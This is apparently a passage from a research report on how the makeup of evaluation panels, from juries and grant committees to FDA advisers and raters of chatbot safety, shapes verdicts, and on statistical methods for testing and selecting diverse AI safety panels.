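| Associate professorships | −2.8† | −1.0† |
| Full professorships | −2.2 | +1.7† |

In both countries, women on the committee made a clear difference only when the evaluators worked further from the candidate's subject. That would make sense if people fall back on stereotypes when they know too little to judge the work, although it's odd that the stereotypes had more influence when women were present. Full professorships in Spain were an exception, with the result that supporters of quotas might have hoped for. Bagues and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to something about Spain or to chance. When they tested 16 groups of disciplines in each country, none of the 32 results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

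Professional connections mattered much more than gender. Having a co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chance of qualifying by 4.7 points in Italy and more than doubled it in Spain. Having a former doctoral supervisor on the committee raised it by about 9 points in Spain. Committee members were drawn at random, so the differences don't arise merely because good candidates have well-placed friends. They also don't show whether those friends were partial or knew the candidate's work better. Women's networks included more women than men's did, but this hardly affected the gender gap because connections were rare. In Italy, the chance that a given candidate and eligible evaluator had written a paper together was about 1.4%.

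The lottery also differed from a quota in that it picked women who were already eligible, and nobody asked them to represent women. Bagues and colleagues note that someone appointed to represent a group might act differently.

### Why the juries and the committees differed

One reason may be that the Florida juries had a much larger gap to close. The gap in conviction rates was 16 percentage points, whereas women were only about 1.5 points less likely to qualify for a professorship than men with similar research records.

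The voting rules also differed. A Florida felony jury usually has six members and must be unanimous, so one person can block a conviction. An Italian candidate needed four votes out of five. A woman's vote for a candidate decided the result only if exactly three of her four colleagues also voted yes, so her slight preference for female candidates would have changed the outcome less often than it changed her vote.

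The newcomers also may not have seen the cases differently from the other members. The Italian votes show that women judged candidates much as their male colleagues did, as one might expect of professors who had built careers in the same discipline. Florida's jurors were members of the public with no shared training, and Black and white residents may have had different experiences of the police. But the verdicts don't show how individual jurors voted. A Black juror may have held out against the rest, or white jurors may have argued more carefully on racially mixed juries.

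No experiment has varied these features one at a time. The voting rule is probably the most useful of them for an organiser, who can decide how many votes a verdict needs but can't choose how biased a panel already is.

### How close should evaluators be to the subject?

A panel can also vary in how close its members' research is to the work they judge. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether this matters by redesigning a real grant competition at an American medical school. They received 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge them. About a third had published on the disease, another third had co-authored papers with someone who had, and the rest had done neither. Each evaluator worked alone and scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned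 proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. Boudreau and colleagues then measured the distance between a proposal and an evaluator by how little these labels overlapped with those on the evaluator's own publications.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest proposals scored about one point lower than the most distant ones, compared with a typical variation of 1.7 points after accounting for general differences between proposals and between evaluators. The pattern held for almost all the evaluators, junior or senior, male or female.

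Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts were harsher because they notice more flaws. If the experts had instead been trying to hold back competitors, they would have been especially harsh on the very closest proposals, or on close proposals that were also highly original, and the study found neither pattern. Nobody could check the evaluations against the proposals' true quality, so the close experts may also have been too critical.

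Distant evaluators gave higher scores than close experts, but their scores varied no more, so adding more distant evaluators would not remove the difference. Ranking the 150 proposals using only their closest experts' scores moved them by an average of 32 places, compared with the 50 expected between two unrelated rankings. Some of this movement must be noise, because the new ranking uses far fewer scores.

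Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most unusual proposals, those that combined terms rarely or never found together in earlier papers. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign originality at random, so these ideas may have been less promising. But if the low scores were a mistake, mixing close and distant experts would not have corrected it, because distance made no clear difference to how harshly evaluators judged originality.

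*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports later experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, saw other people's scores and could then revise their own. Varying how close the other evaluators' expertise was to the participant's own had no measurable effect. Participants were more likely to lower their scores after seeing worse ones than to raise them after seeing better ones. One strict member could therefore pull a whole panel's scores down, whatever that person's field.

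#### Knowledge and partiality at the NIH

Evaluators who know the applicants and discuss the proposals may favor work in their own area. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH grant reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

Reviewers may favour familiar applicants because their work is better, which makes the bias hard to identify. Some members of NIH committees are permanent and others temporary. Li compared applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. According to an appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, such applicants were similar in quality. If permanent members have more say, a difference in the applicants' success therefore points to those members' influence rather than the quality of the work.

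Familiarity also helped committees recognise good research. According to Boudreau and colleagues' summary of the study, funding decisions tracked a citation-based measure of quality more closely when an applicant had a link to the committee. Citations are an imperfect measure here, because researchers in a close-knit field may cite one another partly out of habit. Using this measure, Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. Replacing reviewers who have links to applicants with impartial outsiders might therefore lower the quality of the research the NIH funds.

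Li found that NIH reviewers favoured work near their own, whereas the medical school's evaluators marked such work down. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the procedures may explain the difference. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and meet to discuss them, so a member who likes an applicant's work can argue for it. The medical school's evaluators did not see applicants' names or meet to discuss the proposals. Both results could hold for the same person, who might spot more flaws than an outsider would and still speak up for a respected colleague.

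Partiality can also do harm that would not show up in a measure of funded projects. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks "clubby."

### Financial ties on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, asks committees of outside advisers to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The votes don't bind the agency, but it acted as the committees recommended in 262 of 298 cases between 2010 and 2021, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. The high rate of agreement doesn't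 prove that the votes were decisive, because both sides look at much the same evidence.

Many FDA advisers have financial ties to drug companies. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, found conflicts among voting members in from 15% to over 70% of meetings. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the records of 1,379 committee members to see whether such ties were associated with favourable votes. The members had cast almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), which publishes the journal where the study appeared.

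Members with ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour, but this was not true of members who also had ties to its competitors. The association was strongest for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Their odds of voting in its favour were about five times those of members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, one of these board members would have a chance of about 83%.

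These ties were not random, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the lotteries provide. A specialist who already thought well of a drug might be more willing to advise its maker, and the maker might be more willing to ask. People who work for several companies may have interests that offset one another, or they may be the experts most in demand. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) adds that members with ties to industry may also know more, so a well-informed adviser who votes for a good drug could look biased in a simple comparison. The paper therefore uses a voting model that estimates each member's skill separately from any bias linked to a financial tie.

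A biased vote doesn't always change a committee's verdict. The trade journalist Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, described research arguing that conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result. On a committee of 13 whose members vote independently, raising one member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 83% raises the chance of a majority for approval from 50% to about 58% if the other 12 are each as likely to vote yes as no. If each of the other 12 has a 70% chance of voting yes, the same bias adds less than 3 percentage points. Bias is more likely to change the verdict when the committee is closely divided, or when several members have ties to the same company.

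FDA committees also include patient and consumer representatives, who bring lived experience or a public perspective. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that some of these representatives are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. The FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to its scientists' ties. An AI safety panel that recruited people harmed by a chatbot through a campaign group would need to ask who funds the group, just as it would ask an engineer about past employers.

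### What carries over to AI safety panels

The results on gender and race apply only loosely to AI safety panels, which judge systems, whereas juries and academic committees judge people, some of whom share an evaluator's social group. The effects of knowing a candidate are probably more relevant, because evaluators may have worked with a developer's staff or hope to. These effects could also matter more often in AI safety, where many specialists already know one another. Academic evaluators drawn from a whole discipline nationwide rarely had to assess their own co-authors.

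Li's findings give some support to Zenner's case for accepting some experts with past ties to industry. But Li weighed partiality against expertise in research grant decisions, where a bad choice usually wastes one project's money. If a safety panel is too lenient with a developer, it may miss a serious danger, and a small net benefit from expertise might not make up for that.

The FDA votes are a reason to ask whether an evaluator depends on one developer or several. A red teamer with contracts from four competing companies has less reason to favour any one of them. This doesn't help when the companies share an interest, such as when a panel estimates how dangerous advanced AI is in general or advises on rules that would bind all four.

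An organiser also can't assume that a particular kind of expert will make a panel stricter. Suppose a virologist joins a group of software engineers. When scoring a model's laboratory advice alone, without knowing who built the model, the virologist may well be harsher than the engineers. But the virologist may defend a company in a discussion if they admire its scientists. The virologist may also change how the others judge, as seems to have happened with the men on the Italian committees. For example, the engineers might leave every biological question to the virologist and stop looking for problems themselves.

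## How can one test whether diversity changed an assessment?

Suppose an organiser adds a virologist to a panel of engineers and the verdict changes. The virologist's training may be the reason, but the verdict might also have changed if the organiser had added another engineer or asked the original panel again a month later. To attribute the change to diversity, the organiser needs to know what a less varied panel of the same size would have concluded from the same material. They also need to decide in advance what sort of change would count.

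### Five outcomes that can disagree

A more diverse panel can reach a different verdict, rank models in a different order, find new failures, have more or less agreement among its members, or come closer to a result that is learned later. In the invented example below, a uniform panel and a mixed panel each judge 50 answers from chatbot A and 50 from chatbot B. Later evidence shows that 10 of A's answers and 15 of B's were unsafe.

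| Outcome | Uniform panel | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers called unsafe | 14 | 30 |
| Chatbot that looks less safe | A (8 against 6) | B (17 against 13) |
| Unsafe answers found, out of 25 | 13 | 20 |
| Unanimous verdicts, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 87 | 85 |

The mixed panel found seven more unsafe answers than the uniform panel and correctly identified B as the less safe chatbot. But it raised ten false alarms, compared with one, so it got slightly more answers wrong. A red team would probably prefer the mixed panel, because a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm. Someone who judged panels by their agreement would prefer the uniform one.

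An organiser who checks all five outcomes and reports whichever has changed will often find a change even if diversity had no effect. If each outcome has a 5% chance of a false positive and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%.

Rankings are especially easy to change. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States chat with pairs of AI models and pick the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One model from the French company Mistral came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. These rankings reflect overall preferences, and the study gives much weaker evidence about safety rankings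 because participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits if developers believe that recruitment matters.

A ranking can change for reasons unrelated to diversity. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, could change which model came first. The study searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so removing the same number at random would have much less effect. Still, an organiser should check how much rankings differ between two panels of the same kind before attributing a difference between a uniform panel and a mixed one to diversity.

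Accuracy is the hardest outcome to measure, because it needs a reference that doesn't come from the panels. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses expert labels as the reference and scores each demographic group on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items a group flagged that were unsafe according to the reference, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the group flagged. In the invented example, the uniform panel has 93% precision and 52% recall, while the mixed panel has 67% precision and 80% recall. Using both measures stops a panel from looking good by flagging nearly everything. But expert labels are a weak substitute for a known result. In that dataset, only about four of the five experts agreed on the rating of a typical image, and a group that noticed a harm the experts had overlooked would lose precision.

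Where evaluators disagree about values, a test can show only that a mixed panel reaches different verdicts, not more accurate ones.

### Randomly assigning evaluators to panels

The most direct test is to set up many panels and let chance decide who sits on which:

1. Recruit a pool of qualified evaluators and record the traits of interest, such as discipline.
2. Fix the makeup of each kind of panel, for example five engineers, or three engineers and two clinicians.
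3. Draw the members at random from the people in each discipline.
4. Give every panel the same material, instructions, time and voting rule.
5. Compare the panels on the outcome chosen beforehand.

Setting a panel's makeup in advance matters because a purely random draw often leaves out small groups. If clinicians are 10% of the pool, 59% of randomly drawn panels of five will have none. *NUTMEG* (2025) found in simulated data that the smaller a minority's share of the pool, the more ratings per item its method needed to recover the minority's opinion.

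When every panel rates the same items, differences in the panels' strictness can't be confused with differences in the quality of their items. Saakyan and colleagues call this a crossed design. In a nested design, each group rates its own items. One of their eight datasets, CulturalFrames, was nested, and raters' cultural region explained 18% of the variation in their strictness, compared with 0.4% to 7.6% in the other seven. Leaving CulturalFrames out reduces the average from 5.1% to 3.2%. The nested design may not be the only reason for the higher figure, because its questions were about stereotypes, on which cultures may really differ more.

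#### Deliberate mismatching

An organiser can also have each evaluator judge some material that suits their background and some that doesn't. Suppose clinicians call 50% of medical answers unsafe and engineers call 35% of the same answers unsafe. The clinicians might have noticed more medical dangers, or they might just be stricter. Having both groups judge cybersecurity answers helps to tell which. If clinicians call 30% of those unsafe and engineers 35%, the clinicians are not stricter in general. The clinicians' rate is 15 points higher than the engineers' on medical answers but 5 points lower on cybersecurity answers, and this 20-point difference measures the effect of matching evaluators to subjects.

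It is hard to tell whether evaluators' specialties changed an assessment when nobody planned who would judge cases outside their specialty. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians judging AI answers to medical questions disagreed about as often within their own specialty as outside it. But the data didn't include specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the cases each physician had judged, and they warn that this was too rough to rule out an effect of specialty.

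#### How many panels a test needs

Random assignment takes a lot of people. Suppose uniform panels call a borderline answer unsafe 30% of the time, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% among mixed panels, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The number of panels needed of each kind is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

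The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₂ = 0.45, the result is 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160. The table gives the numbers for other increases, assuming that each panel has five members and nobody sits on more than one.

| Rise in "unsafe" verdicts | Panels of each kind | Evaluators in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 40 | 400 |
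| 30% to 45% | 160 | 1,600 |
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 3,500 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 13,700 |

Each panel counts as one piece of evidence, rather than each of the 1,600 evaluators, because the members of a panel influence one another and produce a single verdict.

Having each panel judge many answers reduces the number of panels needed, but only up to a point, because a strict panel tends to be strict on all of them. If each panel judges 50 answers and its verdicts on them correlate at 0.2, the number needed falls from 160 panels of each kind to about 35, and adding more answers cannot reduce it below 32. Even 35 panels of each kind would require 350 evaluators, more than the 272 experts in the Delphi study on AI risks.

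### Drawing many small panels from a large pool

Resampling needs far fewer people. Researchers collect independent judgements of the same items from a large pool, then use a computer to draw small panels from it and calculate what each would have decided. The 104 people who rated the same 350 conversations for Google's DICES dataset could form about 92 million different panels of five.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. For each image, they drew one panel from a single group and another from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. They counted an image as one that only the group would flag if, in at least half of the draws, the group's panel flagged it and the other panel did not. All the panels were the same size, so size could not explain the differences. But the study compared extremes, such as a panel of only Black raters and a panel with none. Adding one Black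 rater to a panel of five should usually change fewer verdicts.

The panels being compared must be the same size, because size alone can change the result. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that scoring two AI classifiers against a large panel's majority vote can give the wrong ranking of how well they serve individual people's preferences, even when scoring them against single raters gives the right one. A majority vote treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike, so it discards information about how many people a classifier's answer would suit.

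Resampling works for rankings too. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias et al., 2026) defines a ranking's stability as its average correlation with the rankings that random, equal-sized subsets of the evaluators would produce. A stability of 1 means that every subset puts the models in the same order. The paper argues that majority-vote rankings are unstable whenever a single vote decides an item. However, a changed item alters the order only if the models' scores are close. An organiser could calculate stability separately for uniform and mixed subsets. High stability wouldn't prove that a ranking was right, because evaluators who share a bias will reproduce that bias in every subset.

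#### Allowing for chance

Small groups can seem to disagree by chance. This affects the estimate by Saakyan and colleagues that about 10% of items were culturally sensitive. They counted items that exactly one of four cultural groupings would probably call unsafe, and accepted groupings with as few as three raters for an item. If two groupings had identical opinions, and half the people in each considered an item unsafe, their method would label that item culturally sensitive about 22% of the time with three raters from each. Such false labels are rarer with more raters or when opinion is less evenly split, but they probably inflate the estimate. When Saakyan and colleagues required more certainty before counting an item, the share fell to about 3%. Shuffling the raters' cultural labels and repeating the calculation would show how much of either figure is due to chance.

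Drawing more panels from the same pool doesn't add people to it. If the pool has only three clinicians, a million mixed panels will all draw on those three, and their personal habits will look like the habits of their profession.

#### What happens between members

Resampling combines judgements made separately, so it can't show whether a clinician would have persuaded the engineers or whether the engineers would have deferred. For example, men on Italian academic committees seem to have voted differently when a woman was present, which resampling men's votes from all-male committees would not have shown.

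A modest number of live panels could fill this gap. Each member would record an initial judgement before the discussion, and the organiser would work out the verdict these judgements imply. A consistent difference between that verdict and the final one would show the effect of discussion. If the difference were larger for mixed panels than for uniform ones, diversity would have changed the discussion as well as the initial judgements.

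### Agreement within and between groups

Before testing different mixes of evaluators, it helps to know whether the members of a group share a perspective at all. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure this in three steps. *In-group cohesion* is how far members of a group agree with each other, usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha. *Cross-group cohesion* is calculated in a similar way from pairs made up of one member and one outsider. Dividing the first by the second gives the *group association index*, or GAI:

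GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between members and outsiders

An index of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. The table shows some results for the 104 DICES raters.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latino raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
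| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested which results chance could explain by shuffling the raters' demographic profiles many times while leaving their ratings untouched. A group's real value counts as significant only if few of the shuffled values are as extreme. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one index in this table, the one for white men, remained significant.

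A high index is evidence that a group shares a perspective, but not that the perspective is more accurate. White men agreed with each other largely because they called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. A low index is a reason to recruit several people from a group rather than leave it out. Asian women disagreed so much among themselves that one could hardly represent the rest.

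The index can also be high when agreement is poor both within a group and with outsiders. In a second dataset, about offensive social media posts, raters aged over 50 from China and culturally related countries had an index of 2.2. Their agreement with each other was only 0.137, but their agreement with outsiders was lower, at 0.061.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest comparing the highest group index for each trait, such as age or ethnicity, to decide which traits to prioritise in recruitment. This favours traits that divide the pool into many small groups, because the highest of many imprecise estimates tends to be too high.

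### Dividing the variation with a multilevel model

A multilevel model estimates the influence of items, groups and individuals together. In a simple version, each rating is a sum:

rating = overall average + item + group + evaluator + remainder

The item term measures how unsafe evaluators as a whole find an item, and the group term measures how much a group's average rating differs from those of other groups. The evaluator term measures how much one person's strictness differs from their group's. The remainder includes noise and individual reactions to particular items. Researchers usually fit the model first without the group term and then with it, to see how much of the variation between evaluators the groups explain. They can add another term to test whether a group's strictness depends on the topic, as the Rasch model does for individuals.

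The increase in explained variation from adding demographics to a model is a poor measure of their effect if the model already has a term for every rater. In the study by Homan and colleagues, a model with terms only for raters and conversations explained 58.8% of the variation in safety ratings. Adding demographics and the round of data collection raised this only to 60.4%, but demographics could still have mattered. If one group rated more strictly than others, the first model would already have accounted for that through the terms for the group's individual members.

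Borgohain and Mariathas applied a multilevel model to 60,896 pass-or-fail judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether an AI answer met one rubric criterion. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Seven physicians stood out from the rest, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing a few harsh or lenient evaluators would therefore have done little to reduce disagreement.

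Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% as physicians' inconsistent reactions to particular cases. But their model had no term for the case, so this figure also includes real differences in quality between answers. Their data allow a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For pass-or-fail judgements, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case accounts for about 61% of the variation, and differences between cases, including the criteria, account for the other 39%.

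Evaluators' strictness can matter far more than it did among these physicians. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined AI models that judged answers in the AILuminate safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variation, and differences in how judges scored particular items accounted for another 16.7%. A consistently strict judge needs recalibrating or replacing, but when judges disagree about particular items, those items need a closer look.

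These methods help little with a pool of ten experts. If only two are virologists, the model can't be used to separate views common among virologists from the personal views of those two.

### A worked critique: team diversity and reliability

In 2025, Niu and colleagues used the 36,400 ratings from the same 104 DICES raters to argue that diverse teams are more reliable. Asian raters called 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, white raters 28.7%, and everyone else 33.9%. Only 21 of the raters were Asian and 25 were white, which limits how far the result generalises, however many ratings each person gave.

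The statistical evidence for the gap (*p* = .025) also probably applies only to conversations about gender and sexuality. That was the baseline topic in a model that let the gap vary by topic, and the main estimate in such a model usually applies only to the baseline. For health conversations, the estimated gap was only about a third as large. Niu and colleagues also call the percentages "detection rates", which assumes that a rater who said "unsafe" was right.

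Niu and colleagues simulated teams of 3 to 10 people in 12 combinations of Asian, white and other raters. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten. Reliability correlated with diversity at 0.579, and they concluded that diversity improves reliability.

The larger teams in this comparison tended to be more diverse, so the correlation mixes the effects of size and composition. These effects could have been separated, because the diversity measure that Niu and colleagues used depends only on each group's share of the team. They used Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is that share. A team of three with one person from each of three groups scores 1.10, and so does a team of nine with three from each. A team of any size drawn entirely from one group scores 0.

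It is also unclear what quantity rose in Niu and colleagues' study. They describe it as pairwise reliability, but *AltRA-Test* (2026) shows that when panel members are drawn uniformly at random, the expected agreement between two of them doesn't depend on the panel's size. The agreement levels that Prabhakaran and colleagues found among these raters imply that two of them would give the same answer roughly 62 to 65% of the time. That fits the figure for teams of three but not for teams of ten. If the measure instead reflects how repeatable a team's majority verdict is, it should rise with team size even when all members come from the same group.

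The correlation of 0.579 is weaker evidence than its reported *p*-value, below 0.01, suggests. With 12 combinations of raters, the *p*-value would be about 0.05. The reported value probably comes from counting each combination four times, once per topic.

#### A rerun that would separate size from diversity

A better test could use the same data to compare teams of three and teams of nine, with each team drawn either entirely from one group or equally from three. This would separate the effect of a team's composition from the effect of its size. It would be better to keep Black, Latino and multiracial raters as separate groups than to combine them as "other", because Prabhakaran and colleagues found that some of these groups agreed among themselves more than others did.

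For each team, the researchers would record the majority verdict and the agreement between pairs of members. They would also count missed dangers and false alarms separately, using the labels that Google's safety specialists gave all 350 conversations. Both counts matter because the specialists called more conversations unsafe than the public did, so a team that said "unsafe" more often would match more of the specialists' warnings even if it had no special insight.

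To allow for chance, the researchers would repeat the analysis with the raters' ethnic labels shuffled. They would also vary the pool of people from each group from which they drew teams, so that the uncertainty reflected having only 21 Asian raters, not thousands of simulated teams. They might find that mixed teams agree less but miss fewer dangers, in which case measuring reliability alone would make diversity look harmful.

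### What an assessor with one small panel can do

Most assessors have one panel and can't run any of these experiments. They can still find out whether the verdict depends on a particular member by leaving out one person at a time and recalculating it. For a panel of five that votes by majority, the possible results are:

| Vote | After removing one member | After removing two members |
|---|---|---|
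| 5–0 or 4–1 | Verdict always survives | Verdict always survives |
| 3–2 | Survives in 2 cases out of 5, becomes a tie in 3 | Survives in 7 cases out of 10, reverses in 3 |

*DramaGrow* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge drama serials, applied this check to 135 comparisons that five people had each made. The survival rates matched the table, as they must for any panel of five. The more useful result was that 21 of the 135 verdicts (16%) were decided by a single vote. A safety assessor could publish the same count for its own verdicts.

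Removing one evaluator at a time also works as a check on risk estimates. Suppose three evaluators estimate a risk at 5%, 15% and 34%, and the limit for releasing the system is an average of 20%. The average is 18%, so the system passes. It would still pass without the middle estimate (19.5%) or the highest (10%), but it would fail without the lowest (24.5%). The report should say that the pass depends on one evaluator.

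An assessor can test whether a verdict depends on one profession by removing all of that profession's votes and recounting. Suppose two of three engineers pass a system, while the third engineer and two clinicians fail it. The system fails by three votes to two, but without the clinicians it would pass by two to one. The verdict therefore depended on the clinicians' votes, and the assessor can publish the clinicians' reasons. The recount alone doesn't show that clinical training made the difference, since removing the dissenting engineer and either clinician would also reverse the verdict.

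A verdict that stays the same whichever evaluator is removed may still be wrong. If five evaluators share a bias, they can vote 5–0, and removing any one of them won't change the result. An assessor can report that the verdict doesn't depend on any one member, but not that a panel with different training would have agreed.

If assessors record each panel member's first judgement, final vote and professional background, along with the material judged, other researchers can later combine the results of many small panels. A single assessor is unlikely to convene 160 panels of each kind, but several organisations using the same test items and voting rule could approach that number over time. They would need to agree on how to assign members, because otherwise the pooled results would mix the effect of diversity with the effect of each organisation's way of choosing members.

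## How can a panel be selected so that its members do not share the same bias?

If every member of a panel makes the same mistake, recounting the votes won't reveal it, so the organiser has to guard against shared mistakes when choosing the members. No selection procedure guarantees that the members' errors will differ, but a careful one requires the organiser to state in advance which shared errors would matter and then look for people who are unlikely to make them.

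### A selection procedure

1. State the question. "Is this chatbot safe?" points to no particular expertise, whereas "How often would its answers keep a suicidal user from getting help?" points to several kinds. EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014), written for the EU's food safety agency, starts from the decision and works back to the quantities that experts need to estimate.
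2. List the ways in which the whole panel might be wrong. The organiser can imagine that the verdict has failed badly a year later and write down possible reasons. This should happen before anyone suggests names, because it is awkward to discuss the blind spots of people who have already accepted.
3. Turn the list into traits. If a panel might miss a danger because all its members work in hospitals, then place of work matters and somebody should come from elsewhere.
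4. Build a wide list of candidates from unconnected sources, such as professional registers, conference programmes, organisations of affected people and an open call. Each source leaves out different people.
5. Divide the candidates into strata, meaning groups that share one of the chosen traits, and draw by lot within each. The lottery stops the organiser from picking friends, or people whose verdict is easy to guess.
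6. Check the interests of those drawn. Anyone with a disqualifying tie should give way to someone from the same stratum, or the check may remove a whole kind of expert.
7. Record who declined, and why. Critics of a company may refuse to work under its confidentiality terms, and a reader of the verdict should know that they are missing.

The European Commission's (2016) rules for its expert groups require part of this, namely a public call that states the selection criteria and gives applicants at least four weeks to apply.

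The third step is the easiest to overdo. CoARA's *Multidimensional “diversity” in evaluation committees* (2026), from a coalition for reforming research assessment, advises defining as many dimensions of diversity as possible. But three yes-or-no traits produce eight combinations, enough to fill a panel of eight, and a fourth produces sixteen. An organiser with few seats should consider only traits that could plausibly cause an error on the question at hand.

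An organiser who only imagines which groups a panel might lack will miss some. Kahn and Kohli reviewed who had written about the privacy of phone data in aid programmes and noticed that Togo's villagers were missing. An organiser can do the same with earlier assessments of similar systems by listing the contributors' backgrounds and noting which groups never appear.

### How recruitment narrows a panel

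In snowball recruitment, people already on the list suggest others. This is quick and finds specialists whom a search would miss, but it favours people who are already well known, even when nobody dislikes lesser-known institutions. Suppose a field has equal numbers of researchers at famous and obscure institutions. Those at famous institutions give 90% of their recommendations to one another, and the rest give 40% of theirs to researchers at famous institutions, because they have heard of them. Starting from a balanced list, 65% of the people recommended will come from famous institutions. If those recommended then suggest others in the same way, the share will rise to about 73% in the next round and approach 80% in later ones.

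Letting experts nominate themselves can also bias a panel. Suppose half the experts in a field worry about a risk. If 40% of them volunteer but only 10% of the others do, 80% of the panel will be worried experts. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not change that percentage. The Delphi study of AI risks relied partly on referrals and volunteers, so it may have had this problem.

Drawing lots among volunteers doesn't remove the bias in who volunteers, because people who stayed away can't be drawn. An organiser can estimate this bias by asking everyone invited, including those who decline, one short question about how serious they think the risk is. If those who decline are much less worried than those who accept, the organiser can report the difference. Snowball recruitment, in which participants suggest other participants, also becomes less narrow if each person may suggest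 only two people, one of whom must be someone they disagree with.

### Reputation and accuracy

Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues for choosing evaluators by reputation. The company sells evaluations of how AI models handle politics and breaking news, so it benefits if developers believe that prominent experts are worth paying for. It wants people who can reason dispassionately about contested issues and who have spent decades building a public reputation, which it says makes them harder to pressure than anonymous raters. It also wants different types of expert, because a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic assessing a disputed military strike might each catch distortions that the others miss. It gives less weight to political balance and warns that striving for a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of independent thinking.

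Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether respected experts are more accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated everyone's expertise, including their own, from 0 to 10. They also answered five to ten factual questions from their field, whose answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments.

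The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even though most people in some workshops were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. But the higher-rated people were not significantly more accurate in any of the six workshops, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them.

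Their data suggest that reputation predicts accuracy slightly better than that. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship, and in four of the six the higher-rated people did somewhat better on their first answers. Combining the six results gives a correlation between status and accuracy of about 0.19, just short of statistical significance. If that figure is right, the more respected of two experts will be more accurate about 56% of the time. The true relationship may be a little stronger, because luck strongly affects scores on a test of five to ten questions.

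When economists and psychologists forecast the results of a behavioural experiment, full professors did no better than PhD students, and researchers with many citations did no better than those with few, according to *SSC Journal Club*.

These results concern questions with a right answer, so they don't refute Forum AI's claim that fame protects an expert's independence. But the company offers no evidence for that claim, and fame could instead reduce independence, because someone known for a position has more to lose by abandoning it. The company also doesn't explain how it checks that an expert is dispassionate, which people judge poorly in themselves. It could ask candidate experts to score pairs of answers that differ only in which political party they describe, and see whether the scores change.

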